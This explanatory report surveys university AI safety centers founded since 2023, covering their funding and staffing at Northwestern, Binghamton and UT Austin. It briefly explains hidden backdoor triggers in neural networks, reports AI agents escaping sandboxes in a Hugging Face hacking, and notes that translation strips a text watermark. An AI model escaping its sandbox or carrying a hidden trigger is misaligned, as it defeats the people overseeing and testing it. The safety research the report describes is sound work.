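# New university AI safety centers and professorships since 2023

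## What a university AI safety center is and how it is paid for

A university AI safety center is a research unit, separate from the university's ordinary departments, that works to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The harm may come from malfunction, misuse, or a loss of human control over the systems. AI alignment is the part of this work that tries to make systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Universities call these units centers, institutes, initiatives or labs, with no fixed rule, and an institute may have sixty staff or only two professors.

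Universities have announced many AI safety centers since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Donors, governments and companies pay for most of them, often for only a few years at a time. How long a center lasts depends largely on its type of funding and on who employs its staff.

### Centers and departments

Most of a university's permanent commitments are in its departments, which teach required courses, supervise degrees and hire professors. Most of their funding comes from tuition and, at public universities, state money. To close a department, a university has to find places for its students and tenured staff, and usually has to go through a long process involving faculty bodies and the governing board. A center often has little more than a director, a purpose and a budget, and a dean or a provost (the chief academic officer) can often approve one without such a process. Its members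 normally keep their department jobs and add the center as a second affiliation.

A university can therefore announce a center without creating any permanent posts. A recent example is the Harvard engineering school's Center for Human-driven AI Research and Methods, which studies how AI tools can build their users' skills instead of eroding them. Harvard Gazette's *How to reject mediocrity* (2026) names three co-founders, Elena Glassman, Krzysztof Gajos and Finale Doshi-Velez, all of whom were already computer science professors at Harvard. Northwestern University launched a university-wide AI hub in much the same way in June 2025. According to Northwestern University's *Northwestern Network for Collaborative Intelligence to empower University-wide use of data science* (2025), the hub belongs to the provost's office, and its two founding directors were already on the faculty, one as a professor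 of medicine and the other as a professor of computer science. Neither is a safety center, but safety centers often start the same way.

A formal appointment to an institute may not increase the number of professors at a university. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, appointed Nada Amin and Sitan Chen as associate faculty for three years from July 1, 2026. Both were already on the Harvard faculty, according to Harvard Gazette's *Nada Amin, Sitan Chen appointed Kempner Institute associate faculty members*. They will keep their faculty jobs even if the institute does not renew their affiliation in 2029.

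A center is quick to set up, gives people in different departments a reason to work together, and gives donors something to support. It may also lead established professors to work on problems they would otherwise have left alone. But the number of new centers doesn't show how many new researchers there are.

### Kinds of money and kinds of posts

A term grant is money for a stated project over a fixed number of years, with no promise of renewal. Government agencies and large foundations mostly give term grants. Universities commonly keep part of a grant to cover buildings and administration, so the researchers have less to spend than the announced sum.

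An expendable gift is a donation that the university may spend in full. It usually has looser conditions than a grant, but it also runs out. An endowment is a donation that the university invests and keeps, spending only a share of its value each year. That share, called the payout rate, is commonly 4 to 5 percent.

Suppose a donor gives $10 million for a new center. If the university treats the money as an expendable gift and spends it evenly over five years, the center has $2 million a year and then nothing (leaving aside interest on the unspent part). If the university endows the same sum at a payout rate of 4.5 percent, the center has

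$10,000,000 × 0.045 = $450,000 a year

indefinitely. The endowed center needs a little over 22 years to spend as much as the other spent in five. The difference in scale is just as large: $450,000 might cover one senior professor and a few doctoral students at an American university, while $2 million could support a fair-sized research group. To pay $2 million a year forever at the same rate, the donor would have to give about $44 million.

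An endowment can keep its buying power indefinitely only if its investments earn the payout rate plus inflation. With a payout rate of about 4.5 percent and inflation of 3 percent, that means a return of about 7.5 percent a year. Many universities apply the payout rate to the fund's average value over several years, so a market fall lowers the payout gradually. The announced amount may also be a pledge that the donor pays in installments, in which case the endowment doesn't reach its full size until the last one arrives.

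Jobs, too, can be funded by temporary or lasting money. Soft money means grants and gifts that pay a salary the university has not promised to continue. Postdoctoral researchers, research engineers and center managers are mostly paid this way, and their contracts usually end when the money does. A tenure-track post is a professorship that the university itself commits to fund. The holder typically faces a review after about six years, and passing it makes the job permanent.

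An endowed chair is a professorship paid for wholly or partly from an endowment. It may be a new position, or a new title and source of salary for someone the university already employs. In 2017, Northwestern's trustees made gifts to establish two endowed chairs in honor of Bill and Cathy Osborn, and a separate matching fund for new chairs contributed to the first. The university gave that first chair to Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist on its faculty since 1999, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Kristian Hammond Named Inaugural Osborn Professor* (2018). Four years later, Hammond became director of a safety center funded by a three-year commitment.

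### The position before 2023, and the thirteen months after ChatGPT

Before 2023, only a handful of university centers worked on serious risks from advanced AI, and most of them depended on donors. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Its largest early backer, the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), gave about $5.5 million. With so few funders, losing one could hurt much of the field. In November 2022, the FTX Future Fund, a new philanthropy that counted AI safety among its main causes, collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose owners had financed it.

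OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Over the following year, prominent scientists spoke publicly about AI risk in blunter terms than before. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. Russell signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the founders of modern machine learning. On May 1, *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton, another of those founders, had left Google to talk freely about the dangers of AI. On May 30, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco.

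In early November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park in England, the United States and Britain each announced a government AI Safety Institute to test advanced AI systems. Britain renamed its institute the UK AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

New grant programs appeared in the same period. The US National Science Foundation opened one for safety research in 2023, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. In October an industry association of leading AI developers announced a fund of more than $10 million, and on December 14 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants. A professor who wanted to start a safety center at the end of 2023 had many more places to apply than a year earlier, but these programs offered term grants for projects, not endowments.

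### Northwestern's center after its first three years

Most of the centers that followed are too new to show what happens when their initial funding ends. The Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) at Northwestern was founded before ChatGPT was released, and its first funding term has already ended.

Northwestern and Underwriters Laboratories announced the center on February 15, 2022. Underwriters Laboratories, now called UL Research Institutes, is a nonprofit that owns a large product-testing company. According to the launch notices from Northwestern Engineering (2022) and Underwriters Laboratories, the nonprofit's Digital Safety Research Institute would provide $7 million over three years, and Northwestern would host the center and lead it jointly with Underwriters Laboratories. That comes to about $2.3 million a year. An endowment with a payout rate of 4.5 percent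 would need to hold roughly $52 million to provide the same income. The published plan covered only the three funded years. Campus Technology's *Research Hub to Explore Safety and Equity in AI* reported that it provided for a first set of projects in year one, then more projects and a search for industry partners in years two and three.

CASMI worked largely as a small grantmaker, so part of the $7 million left Northwestern for other campuses. Its first projects began in spring 2022 at six universities, according to CASMI. A year later the partners funded eight more at seven institutions, according to UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety Research Institute Partnering to Fund New Research Operationalizing Safety*. CASMI's *Projects* lists work at Purdue University on finding and fixing biases in data, at New York University on making data-processing systems more stable, and at the Massachusetts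 Institute of Technology on tracing where data comes from. This safety research focused on preventing malfunction and misuse, and little of it concerned loss of control.

Christopher Cramer, then chief research officer of Underwriters Laboratories, told UIDP, an association of universities and companies, that funding a partner was an effective way to begin work on a subject new to the organization. His example, in UIDP's *New Member Spotlight*, was CASMI. Underwriters Laboratories was meanwhile building its own capacity and would take on more of the research itself, though Cramer expected such partnerships to remain useful for several years. He also said its research spending was rising from $30 million a year to more than $250 million, so CASMI seemed less likely to lose its funding because money ran short than because its sponsor had learned the subject and no longer needed a partner.

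The three years ended in February 2025. Neither Northwestern nor UL Research Institutes appears to have announced a renewal, a replacement funder or a closure, and the signs since then conflict.

Some sources suggest that Northwestern's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) is active. Hammond gave a keynote in May 2025 at MDS-Rely's *2025 Chicago Summer Forum*, and the program listed him as CASMI's director. That autumn he told the university's alumni magazine that CASMI "is funding a dozen projects" on the effects of AI on mental health, children, law, medicine and journalism (quoted in Morris, 2025, *Riding the AI Wave*). In July 2026 the engineering school still had a page for the center, *Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence*, among its industry partnerships.

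Other signs suggest that CASMI has gone quiet. It posted eight news items for November 2024 and two for December, but nothing newer as of July 2026. It used to hold workshops twice a year, but its *Upcoming Events* page showed none in June 2026. By November 2026 the sponsor was presenting its own chatbot assessments, media analysis and testing tools in UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety* without naming Northwestern or CASMI. The university's announcement of its new AI hub, four months after the term ended, did not mention CASMI either, although Hammond had sat on the committee whose work led to the hub.

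None of these signs is strong alone. Universities leave old web pages up for years, and most of the news items were short commentaries by Hammond, who may simply have stopped writing them. His remark about a dozen projects is the best evidence of activity, but it would also fit projects finishing on money already awarded, since funders often let researchers spend what is left after the formal end date. Most likely, CASMI neither closed nor found a second large funding commitment, and it survives mainly as a name, a website and a director. Hammond's professorship did not depend on CASMI.

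### Five tests of durability

A center can fade in this way without anyone deciding to close it, so its closing date is a poor measure of how long it was active. Five tests give a better idea.

1. Years of running costs committed. An American doctorate commonly takes five years or more, so a three-year grant cannot see even one student through from start to finish. A short commitment also sends the director back to fundraising almost as soon as the first people arrive. The useful figure is the number of years the money covers at the planned rate of spending, and the headline sum can be a bad guide to it.

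2. Posts the university guarantees. A professor on a tenure-track post can go on working on AI safety, and training students in it, after the center's money has gone. A researcher on soft money generally has to leave. What counts is the number of posts that exist because of the center. Hammond's chair does not pass, since he held it before CASMI began.

3. Survival of a change of leader or funder. Many centers rest on one professor's reputation and one donor's interest, and either can go without warning. Funders change leaders too. Cramer, who had spoken for the partnership with Northwestern from the start, was interim president of UL Research Institutes when UL Research Institutes' *CASMI Wins 2024 Chicago Innovation Award* appeared in November 2024. The following June the organization appointed James Hudgens, from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, as president and chief executive, as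 UL Research Institutes (2025) announced. Nothing public connects that appointment with CASMI's silence, but a center with a single sponsor is exposed to every such change.

4. Safety research produced. A center may last for decades and drift into general AI work, especially if that is where the next grant is. Durability is worth little here unless the research still bears on serious harm. The harder part of this test is deciding what the center added, because professors who join one often list papers they would have written anyway.

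5. Who can close it. A dean may be able to end a center with a letter, while one that a governing board or a legislature has set up usually needs a decision at that level. Formal power is only part of the matter. Northwestern hosts CASMI and could keep the name for as long as it likes, but under the 2022 arrangement the sponsor paid, and it could bring the work close to a halt by declining to pay again.

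## Binghamton University: a center founded by a donor and a state government

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research is an AI safety center at Binghamton University, a public university in upstate New York and one of the 64 campuses of the State University of New York (SUNY). Governor Kathy Hochul announced the center in January 2026 and launched it on November 10 of that year. Unlike Northwestern's CASMI, which had one sponsor and a three-year term, the center is backed by a private donor and a state government, neither of which has given an end date. At the end of November 2026, the center had two interim directors who work at other universities, a temporary address and a promise of more than 80 participating scientists, but no research results yet.

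### A gift with a condition, and Empire AI

The center grew out of a computing project. In January 2024 Governor Hochul proposed Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities that would share a large computer for AI research. Work on advanced models takes many specialized chips, which few universities can afford. The governor's office argued that large technology companies were gaining control of this equipment and that academic researchers and public interest groups were falling behind.

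On March 26, 2024, while the Legislature was still considering Empire AI, Tom Secunda pledged $5 million to Binghamton to recruit and keep people who work on AI. Secunda co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg LP and earned two degrees at Binghamton in the 1970s. According to WNBF's *Binghamton University's AI Research Boosted With $5M Donation From Alumnus*, the gift depended on Empire AI passing in the state budget. Secunda also publicly urged legislators to support the plan.

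The Legislature approved Empire AI that spring. The governor's press release, published on EIN Presswire as *Empire AI Consortium to Make NYS a Global Leader in AI*, put the cost at over $400 million. The state would pay $250 million in capital funding and SUNY $25 million over ten years, while the founding institutions and private partners, including Secunda, would add more than $125 million. The seven founding members included Columbia, Cornell, New York University and SUNY, and the computer went to SUNY's University at Buffalo.

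The project has since grown to about $500 million, roughly $340 million of it public and $160 million private, according to Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026). Its second machine, Empire AI Beta, went online in August 2026. In EIN Presswire's *Expanding Access to Academic Research*, Hochul called it the most powerful academic AI research computer in the country. Secunda chairs the consortium's board.

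Binghamton had meanwhile set up another AI unit, the Institute for AI and Society, with its share of the $5 million that Hochul announced in April 2025 for AI work at eight SUNY campuses, an average of $625,000 each. Its director, Jeremy Blackburn, already an associate professor there, planned to use Empire AI to study antisemitism online, according to Pipe Dream's *BU to establish 'Institute for AI and Society'*. Less than a year later, the university cited Blackburn's research as an example of the work that its new safety center would build on. How the two units relate is unclear.

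### The $55 million announcement

Governor Hochul announced the center on January 21, 2026. A group of donors led by Secunda would give $30 million, and SUNY would make a $25 million capital investment, according to her office's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). On February 6, Binghamton University's *Binghamton receives largest academic gift in University history to establish AI center* (2026) described the combined $55 million as a record commitment, although the gift in the headline is only the $30 million.

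The $30 million is for operating costs, which the university describes as the center's leadership, faculty researchers and research activities. The $25 million is for a building and equipment. Governments generally keep capital money separate from operating money, so the $25 million would not help pay researchers.

The governor's office credited the gift to a group of donors, while the university credited Secunda alone. Neither named any other donors or said over how many years or on what schedule the gift would be paid. The university calls the gift "operating dollars", which suggests that it is meant to be spent rather than held as an endowment. The governor's office called the combined money "seed funding" and said SUNY and Binghamton would work to maximize the funding available to the center, so the founders apparently expected to need more.

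The state's share was less certain than the January announcement suggested. The governor's office had attributed the $25 million to SUNY, but by February the university was attributing it to the governor and the Legislature. In March, Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* called the $25 million "proposed" and said the university was still advocating for the state funding needed to build a permanent home for the center. New York's fiscal year begins on April 1, so "proposed" may have meant only that budget talks were still going on.

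The public statements do not make clear whether the state budget granted the money. In November, FingerLakes1.com's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) listed "an initial $25 million SUNY research investment" among the center's resources, without calling it proposed. SUNY has most likely committed the $25 million in some form, since it would be odd for the sum to keep appearing seven months into the fiscal year if the Legislature had refused it. But neither the state nor the university appears to have published a budget line, a site or a construction date.

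The center's premises are therefore temporary. In January the university planned to look for space over the summer, and by March it had settled on an existing building at 4736 Vestal Parkway. As a condition of the capital money, Binghamton also agreed to rebrand itself so that its name and logo fit more closely with SUNY's.

### Who the 80 scientists are

The November launch came a week after the election for governor. This was the same center from January, with a larger plan and its first named leaders, though some outlets reported it as a new "research institute". Hochul said the center would bring together more than 80 scientists to test advanced AI systems independently of the companies that make them.

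News outlets described the center's roughly 80 scientists differently. In FingerLakes1.com's fuller account, the center is a statewide network and the scientists stay at their home institutions. Diario Libre also reported that the 80 experts would come from within the state. Two other reports suggest a large new staff on one campus. Hell Gate, a New York City news site, wrote in *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From It, Too?* (2026) that the center would "employ" about 80 scientists, and CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* described a center at Binghamton where 80 researchers would do the testing.

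The network account is much more plausible. Binghamton University's *New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, the center's home page as of June 2026, listed no staff. A new center could hardly have hired 80 scientists, all from one state, between June and November. Most or all of the 80 are probably professors and researchers who already had jobs at New York universities and have agreed to take part. It is not clear how many work at Binghamton or how much time they will give to the center.

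The state plans a national recruiting effort, so new hires may still follow. It has not said how many posts there will be, and it is not clear which universities would employ the recruits or whether any of the jobs would be tenure-track. The center does not yet meet the second test of durability, which is having posts that the university guarantees.

The center's interim co-directors both hold senior jobs at other universities. Greg Morrisett is dean and vice provost of Cornell Tech, Cornell's campus in New York City, and Jeannette Wing is Columbia University's executive vice president for research. Both are well-known computer scientists who have worked on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program cannot do certain things. They give the center standing that Binghamton might have struggled to win alone. In January, SUNY and Binghamton had promised an immediate national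 search for leaders, but ten months later they had not announced a permanent leader.

### What $30 million can pay for

The number of scientists and the size of the gift don't fit together if the center pays full salaries. Suppose a researcher costs $150,000 a year with benefits, a moderate assumption for a mix of professors and postdoctoral researchers. Then

80 × $150,000 = $12 million a year

and the $30 million would last two and a half years, which is less than CASMI's first term. If the university endowed the gift at a payout rate of 4.5 percent, it would produce $1.35 million a year, enough for nine researchers. To endow all 80, the donors would have had to give about $267 million.

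For a network, the cost falls to $1.2 million a year if the home universities keep paying their own professors and the center covers a tenth of each person's time, or about five weeks a year. The gift would then last 25 years, and an endowment of the same size could cover the cost indefinitely. But a tenth of 80 people's time equals only eight full-time researchers. A center with 20 full-time staff would cost $3 million a year and could run for ten years, with nothing left for travel, administration or doctoral students.

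These sums don't include computing because Empire AI supplies it. That is a major saving for a group that tests large models, and may be worth more to the center than a few extra salaries.

The November plan also included "state operating and capital support" of an unstated amount, FingerLakes1.com reported. The operating support would matter more than the building if it is large. In January the state had offered only capital money, so Secunda and the other donors were paying all the salaries. A yearly operating grant would give the center a second source of salary money that could outlast the gift, although the Legislature would have to renew it in each budget.

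### Research areas and access to models

The university published four research areas in March 2026. The governor's office restated them in November, according to *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026). The two lists match roughly as follows.

| March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety and security: AI systems behave as intended and people do not misuse them | Testing the safety and security of AI systems |
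| Transparency and interpretability: explaining how systems reach their results | Understanding how the systems work |
| Values alignment: ethical guidelines, safeguards and fail-safes | Ensuring that systems behave as intended |
| Repeatable science: standards and shared datasets for using AI in research | Exploring how AI can advance scientific discovery |

Three of the four areas are safety research in the sense used here. The fourth has changed the most. In March it was about making research done with AI reliable, which has some bearing on safety. By November it was about using AI to make discoveries in fields such as medicine and infrastructure. That is ordinary AI research, and it could take up a growing share of the center's time.

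The recruiting plans are more technical and closer to the risks of advanced AI. The state wants people who work on the mathematical limits of AI, formal verification, hardware security, alignment, biosecurity, and the behavior of complex autonomous systems. Morrisett told CBS News that one problem for the center was how to use formal methods to stop AI agents from escaping their sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. Hell Gate noted that agents had escaped their sandboxes earlier in 2026, in the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

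Binghamton's own faculty mostly work on subjects other than loss of control, so the center's safety research will depend heavily on scientists at other universities and on new hires. The university gave five examples of its faculty's AI research in its March answers. The closest match to the center's purpose is the work of Zhaohan Xi, an assistant professor of computing who studies how to make large AI models more secure and reliable. Yu Chen is developing ways to detect AI-generated content, and Thi Tran is working on a framework to reduce clickbait and misinformation on social media. Blackburn studies cyberbullying and hate speech, and Shiqi Zhang develops service robots for people with impaired vision.

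It will also depend on what the center can test. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. In practice, researchers can give questions and tasks to any model on sale and record its responses. They can also examine the internal workings of open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters, by running them on Empire AI. For most of the leading commercial models, researchers would need the developer's help to do this. They would also need it to test any model before release, when a finding could still change or delay the product. Neither the state nor any developer appears to have announced an agreement to give the center such help.

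A new state law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), will only partly help the center. It requires large developers of advanced AI to register with the state by January 1, 2027. From then on, they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and publish safety frameworks describing how they manage severe risks. Researchers at the center will assess the frameworks, according to Hell Gate. This gives the center steady work and a direct way to influence policy. But reviewing a company's account of its safeguards is not the same as testing them, and as Engadget pointed out, the law does not give the center access to unreleased models.

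The center has produced little research so far, which is unsurprising so soon after its launch. Two days after the launch, it opened a three-day, invitation-only meeting of researchers, officials and companies in Binghamton. The meeting was meant to lay the groundwork for research collaboration, with money from the center, Secunda and the state, according to Binghamton University's *Fall Summit*. On November 28, Binghamton University's *Press Releases from the Center of AI Responsibility and Research* listed four entries and no research results. One entry, about a conference, described experts helping to "sharpen focus" for the new center, so the research program was apparently still taking shape.

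### Independent of whom

In January the governor's office called the center the "first-ever independent AI research center at any public university" in the country. Read plainly, that claim is wrong, because the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, also a public university, is ten years older. By June, Binghamton described the center more carefully on its home page as "one of the nation's first centers aimed at ethical AI research". In November the claim changed again, to a narrower one about states that is easier to defend. Hochul spoke of the nation's first statewide AI research institute, in the words of News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026), and Engadget called it the first state-run testing program.

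The word "independent" is harder to judge, since neither the governor nor the university defined it. It most naturally means independence from the companies whose systems the center will test, and New York has a good case for claiming that. No AI company appears among the named funders. Bloomberg LP uses AI in its business but does not compete with the leading developers of general-purpose models. The researchers also have Empire AI, so they don't have to ask a technology company for computing time, which is how many academic groups become dependent on one. Secunda said in January that public trust required "independent, rigorous research that can test systems". A public university can also do such work in the open, as State Senator Toby Ann Stavisky argued in support of the center.

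The public does not know who the other donors are, and the university plans to work with industry partners. Neither fact shows that a company influences the center. But a center that tests commercial products should be able to name everyone who pays for the tests, and this one could do so at no cost.

Independence from the donor is weaker. Secunda led the gift that pays the center's running costs and chairs the board of Empire AI, the consortium that supplies the center's computers. The governor's office describes Secunda as the board's "independent" chair, which presumably means independent of the member universities. Secunda does not control Empire AI alone, since the state has paid for most of it and its members include several large universities. Nothing public suggests that Secunda has tried to steer the center's research. Still, if the center's director fell out with Secunda, the dispute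 could complicate the center's access to computing as well as its funding.

The center has little independence from the state government. The state pays for part of it, the governor announces its progress, and its researchers will review documents that companies file under a state law. Public laboratories often work for the governments that fund them, and this doesn't necessarily compromise their results. But companies unhappy with a finding could call the center an arm of the regulator.

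The governor's position on AI has also changed. When Empire AI began in 2024, Hochul said that "whoever dominates the AI industry will dominate the next chapter of history" and wanted New York to win the race. Two years later she campaigned for reelection partly as a skeptic of AI and promoted a moratorium on new data centers, as Jon Campbell of the radio station WNYC explained in WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026). Hell Gate described an uneasy mix of motives in the state, which wants both to restrain the industry and to profit from it. Either motive could put pressure on the center, because alarming results would help a governor argue for stricter laws and reassuring ones would help attract investment.

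Written rules would protect the center better than the label does. They could establish who appoints the permanent director and whether the state or a donor may see results before publication or delay their release. The university does not appear to have published any such rules.

Criticism on campus has been about other matters. Some students opposed the center in comments on the university's Instagram post in January and wanted the university to focus on student life, such as campus dining, according to the student newspaper Pipe Dream. The university also said on social media that it was not building a data center, and a spokesperson said the center would have "no impact on local resources". That answer is fair for Binghamton, since the computers are in Buffalo. Faculty do not seem to have criticized the center publicly, perhaps because it has not yet hired anyone or taken money from a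 department.

Secunda's support continued through a change of president at Binghamton. Harvey Stenger was still president in April 2025, after the first gift, and Anne D'Alleva held the post by the time of the second, which was six times as large. A change of governor would be a more serious test for the center. Hochul created it by announcement, apparently without a law establishing it, so a successor could leave its operating money out of a budget proposal without having to repeal a statute. If that happened, the participating scientists would keep their jobs at their own universities, and Binghamton would keep only the people it had hired by then and any building the state had paid for.

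## The University of Texas at Austin: groups built on philanthropic grants

The University of Texas at Austin has two AI safety groups, which formed around existing faculty and needed no new building. Both depend on short grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist best known for his work on quantum computing, leads one group, which has $1.65 million over three years. A linguist, a philosopher and a computer scientist lead the other, the AI+Human Objectives Initiative (AHOI), which most likely has $885,000 over two years. Together the groups have about $1 million a year, less than half of what Northwestern's CASMI had.

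### Aaronson's group

Aaronson began working on alignment in 2022, when he took leave from Austin to spend two years at OpenAI. In April 2025 he announced in a blog post, *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, that a grant from Open Philanthropy would let him build a group of students and postdocs. He already had two PhD students and several undergraduates working on alignment. Good Ventures lists the grant as $1,650,000 over three years, for research that combines AI safety with computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who supply most of the money that Coefficient Giving distributes.

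The group started with three topics that Aaronson had thought about at OpenAI. One is interpretability, the study of how a neural network reaches its results. Aaronson and some of his students work closely with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley that his former student Paul Christiano founded. The center's researchers are looking for algorithms that can explain a network's behavior.

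Another topic is cryptographic backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that lets whoever planted it make the network misbehave by adding a secret pattern to the input. Everyone else sees normal behavior. If the trigger relies on a hard enough mathematical problem, finding it is like breaking a code, and ordinary testing won't help.

The group also studies how a system behaves outside its training distribution, that is, in situations unlike the examples it learned from. Learning theory has a classic guarantee for situations that are like the examples. Suppose a program chooses among N possible rules and finds one that fits all of its m training examples. If

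m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule will be wrong on no more than a fraction ε of new cases. With a million possible rules, about 1,850 examples are enough for 99 percent confidence that the error rate is at most 1 percent. But the proof assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the examples. An AI system that behaves well in tests and then meets something new gets no such guarantee, and Aaronson would like to extend the theory to cover it.

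### The case for proofs

Aaronson has long held that a science needs either data or a clear mathematical theory, something outside the researcher that can show when an idea is wrong. In *Reform AI Alignment*, a talk he gave in May 2023, he said that alignment had lacked both until very recently. The field has since gained plenty of data. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk he gave at a workshop at the UK AI Security Institute in October 2025 and published that December, he said that recent progress had been "almost entirely empirical", meaning that researchers tried things and kept what worked. He said the fear is that methods supported only by experiments will fail when people face a system much more capable than themselves.

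The best example of what Aaronson has in mind is a watermark for AI-written text, which he devised at OpenAI before the grant. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, by giving each candidate a probability p and picking one at random according to those probabilities. With the watermark, the program uses a secret key and the preceding words to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate, then picks the candidate with the largest r^(1/p). The numbers look random to anyone without the key. If they were truly random, each candidate would still be picked with probability exactly p, so the watermark does not make the writing worse. But the picked candidates tend to have high values of r, and someone with the key can detect this pattern in a long enough text with more than 99.9 percent confidence.

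The guarantee covers only the exact words. A student can remove the watermark by asking for an essay in French and running it through a translation program. OpenAI never deployed the scheme, partly because it feared losing customers, although Aaronson says Google DeepMind now uses something extremely similar.

Two readers of the April announcement doubted that theory would be much use. One argued that theorists still cannot explain deep learning, and that people will always be skeptical of a theory of alignment built without that explanation. Aaronson called this a fair question. He thought theory could contribute something to interpretability, backdoors, watermarking and a few other areas, though less than experiments would. He also repeated an argument that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had made to him in 2022, that "we tried it and it worked" is no longer good enough when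 the concern is safety.

The other reader worried that theorists were choosing problems that looked important, and asked why proofs would be more useful than engineers' work. Aaronson answered that theoretical computer science had created the foundation of modern cryptography, so he thought it was at least worth finding out whether the field could help with alignment. He added that he had never been much of a software engineer.

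The comparison with cryptography is limited because cryptographers design the systems whose security they prove, while nobody designs the inner workings of a trained neural network. The first reader's objection therefore still applies. Theory looks most promising where people can add a part they designed, such as the watermark, and less promising for the network itself. In the October talk, Aaronson admitted that he still had no systematic answer to what theorists could do, only a collection of problems where theory had helped or plausibly could.

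### The AI+Human Objectives Initiative

AHOI is a network of professors who study the alignment, safety and social impact of AI, with an emphasis on how AI agents make decisions. UT Austin's *The AI+Human Objectives Initiative* lists 13 faculty members, including Aaronson, in fields such as computer science, philosophy, linguistics, economics and journalism.

On November 17, 2025, the university announced on its *Cross-Cutting Themes* page that AHOI had received an award from Coefficient Giving. The announcement named three co-leaders: Kyle Mahowald, an assistant professor of linguistics; Harvey Lederman, a professor of philosophy; and Brad Knox, a research associate professor of computer science. It did not give the amount of the award. A week later, UT Austin's *Cross-Cutting Edge* (2025) described AHOI as a two-year initiative under the grant. In the same piece, Knox said he hoped to connect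 academic researchers with the part of the AI safety movement that grew out of effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

The amount is very probably $885,000. Good Ventures lists a two-year gift of that size to the university for AI safety research and field-building, with Knox and Christian Tarsney, a philosopher in AHOI, as leaders. The term, the purpose and Knox's name match the university's announcement, but the other names differ, perhaps because the leadership changed. The gift is listed under the funder's old name, and AHOI was already holding talks in September 2025, so the university seems to have announced the money some months late.

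### Research so far

Neither group has had long to produce results, and most of their members' research so far began before the grants. It is hard to identify any paper that Aaronson's grant paid for. AHOI's leaders have published more.

Mahowald co-wrote *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), which appeared eight months before the AHOI announcement. The researchers tested whether language models can report accurately on what they know. If they could, developers might learn something about a system's internal state by asking it. The study covered 21 open models and tested them on grammar and on predicting the next word. The researchers measured each model's knowledge directly, from the probabilities it gave to different strings of words, and then asked it about the same material in plain language. If a model had real insight into itself, its answers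 should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model. The researchers found no evidence of this.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also tests introspection, but more directly. A researcher tells a model that on half the trials he will inject a "thought", a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a particular word. The model then has to say whether it detects a thought and, if so, what the thought is about. In a variation, the model reads a record of such a conversation and judges it afterward. The paper concludes that the ability to detect a thought does not depend on what the thought is about. For safety, noticing that something has changed is much less useful than knowing what has changed.

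Knox studies what people want from AI systems. Developers often train language models by asking people to choose between two answers and having an algorithm infer what those people value. The inference depends on a psychological model of how people choose, and Knox argues that designers usually adopt the most common model in their field without checking that it is right. For example, a social media algorithm that treats every click as a sign of value will serve tempting material that people later regret reading. His team has proposed other models of how people form preferences. According to UT Austin, it has also shown that people can be steered toward choosing the way a given model assumes, which makes the algorithm's inferences more accurate.

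Knox also worked on AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, with Austin colleagues in English, psychology, law and computer science. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), which came out of that project, takes one trait at a time and considers what might cause it and whom it might harm. One of the traits is persuasiveness. Earlier experiments had found language models about as persuasive as people, and the paper argues that companions could be more persuasive, since they may know a user intimately and the user may be attached to them. This is a plausible hypothesis, but the paper does not test it. The project was part of Good Systems, the university's research program on ethical AI, so AHOI deserves little credit for it.

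### What $550,000 a year buys

Aaronson's grant comes to $550,000 a year. The university keeps part of that as overhead. UT Austin's *Budgeting, Cost Principles and Tools* gives the normal rate for research on campus as 59.5 percent of most direct costs, with tuition among the exceptions. But Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities to 10 percent of direct costs. If that limit applies to Aaronson's grant, the researchers have

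$550,000 / 1.10 = $500,000 a year.

A PhD student on the grant would cost about $54,000 a year. From August 2026, one UT Austin college, though not the one that includes computer science, pays doctoral research assistants at least $28,798 for a year of half-time work, according to UT Austin's *Graduate Student Employees*. Benefits add about 15 percent. Tuition and health insurance might add $20,600, the amount the engineering school at the University of Alabama at Birmingham budgets in UAB's *Proposal Budget Resources* (2026).

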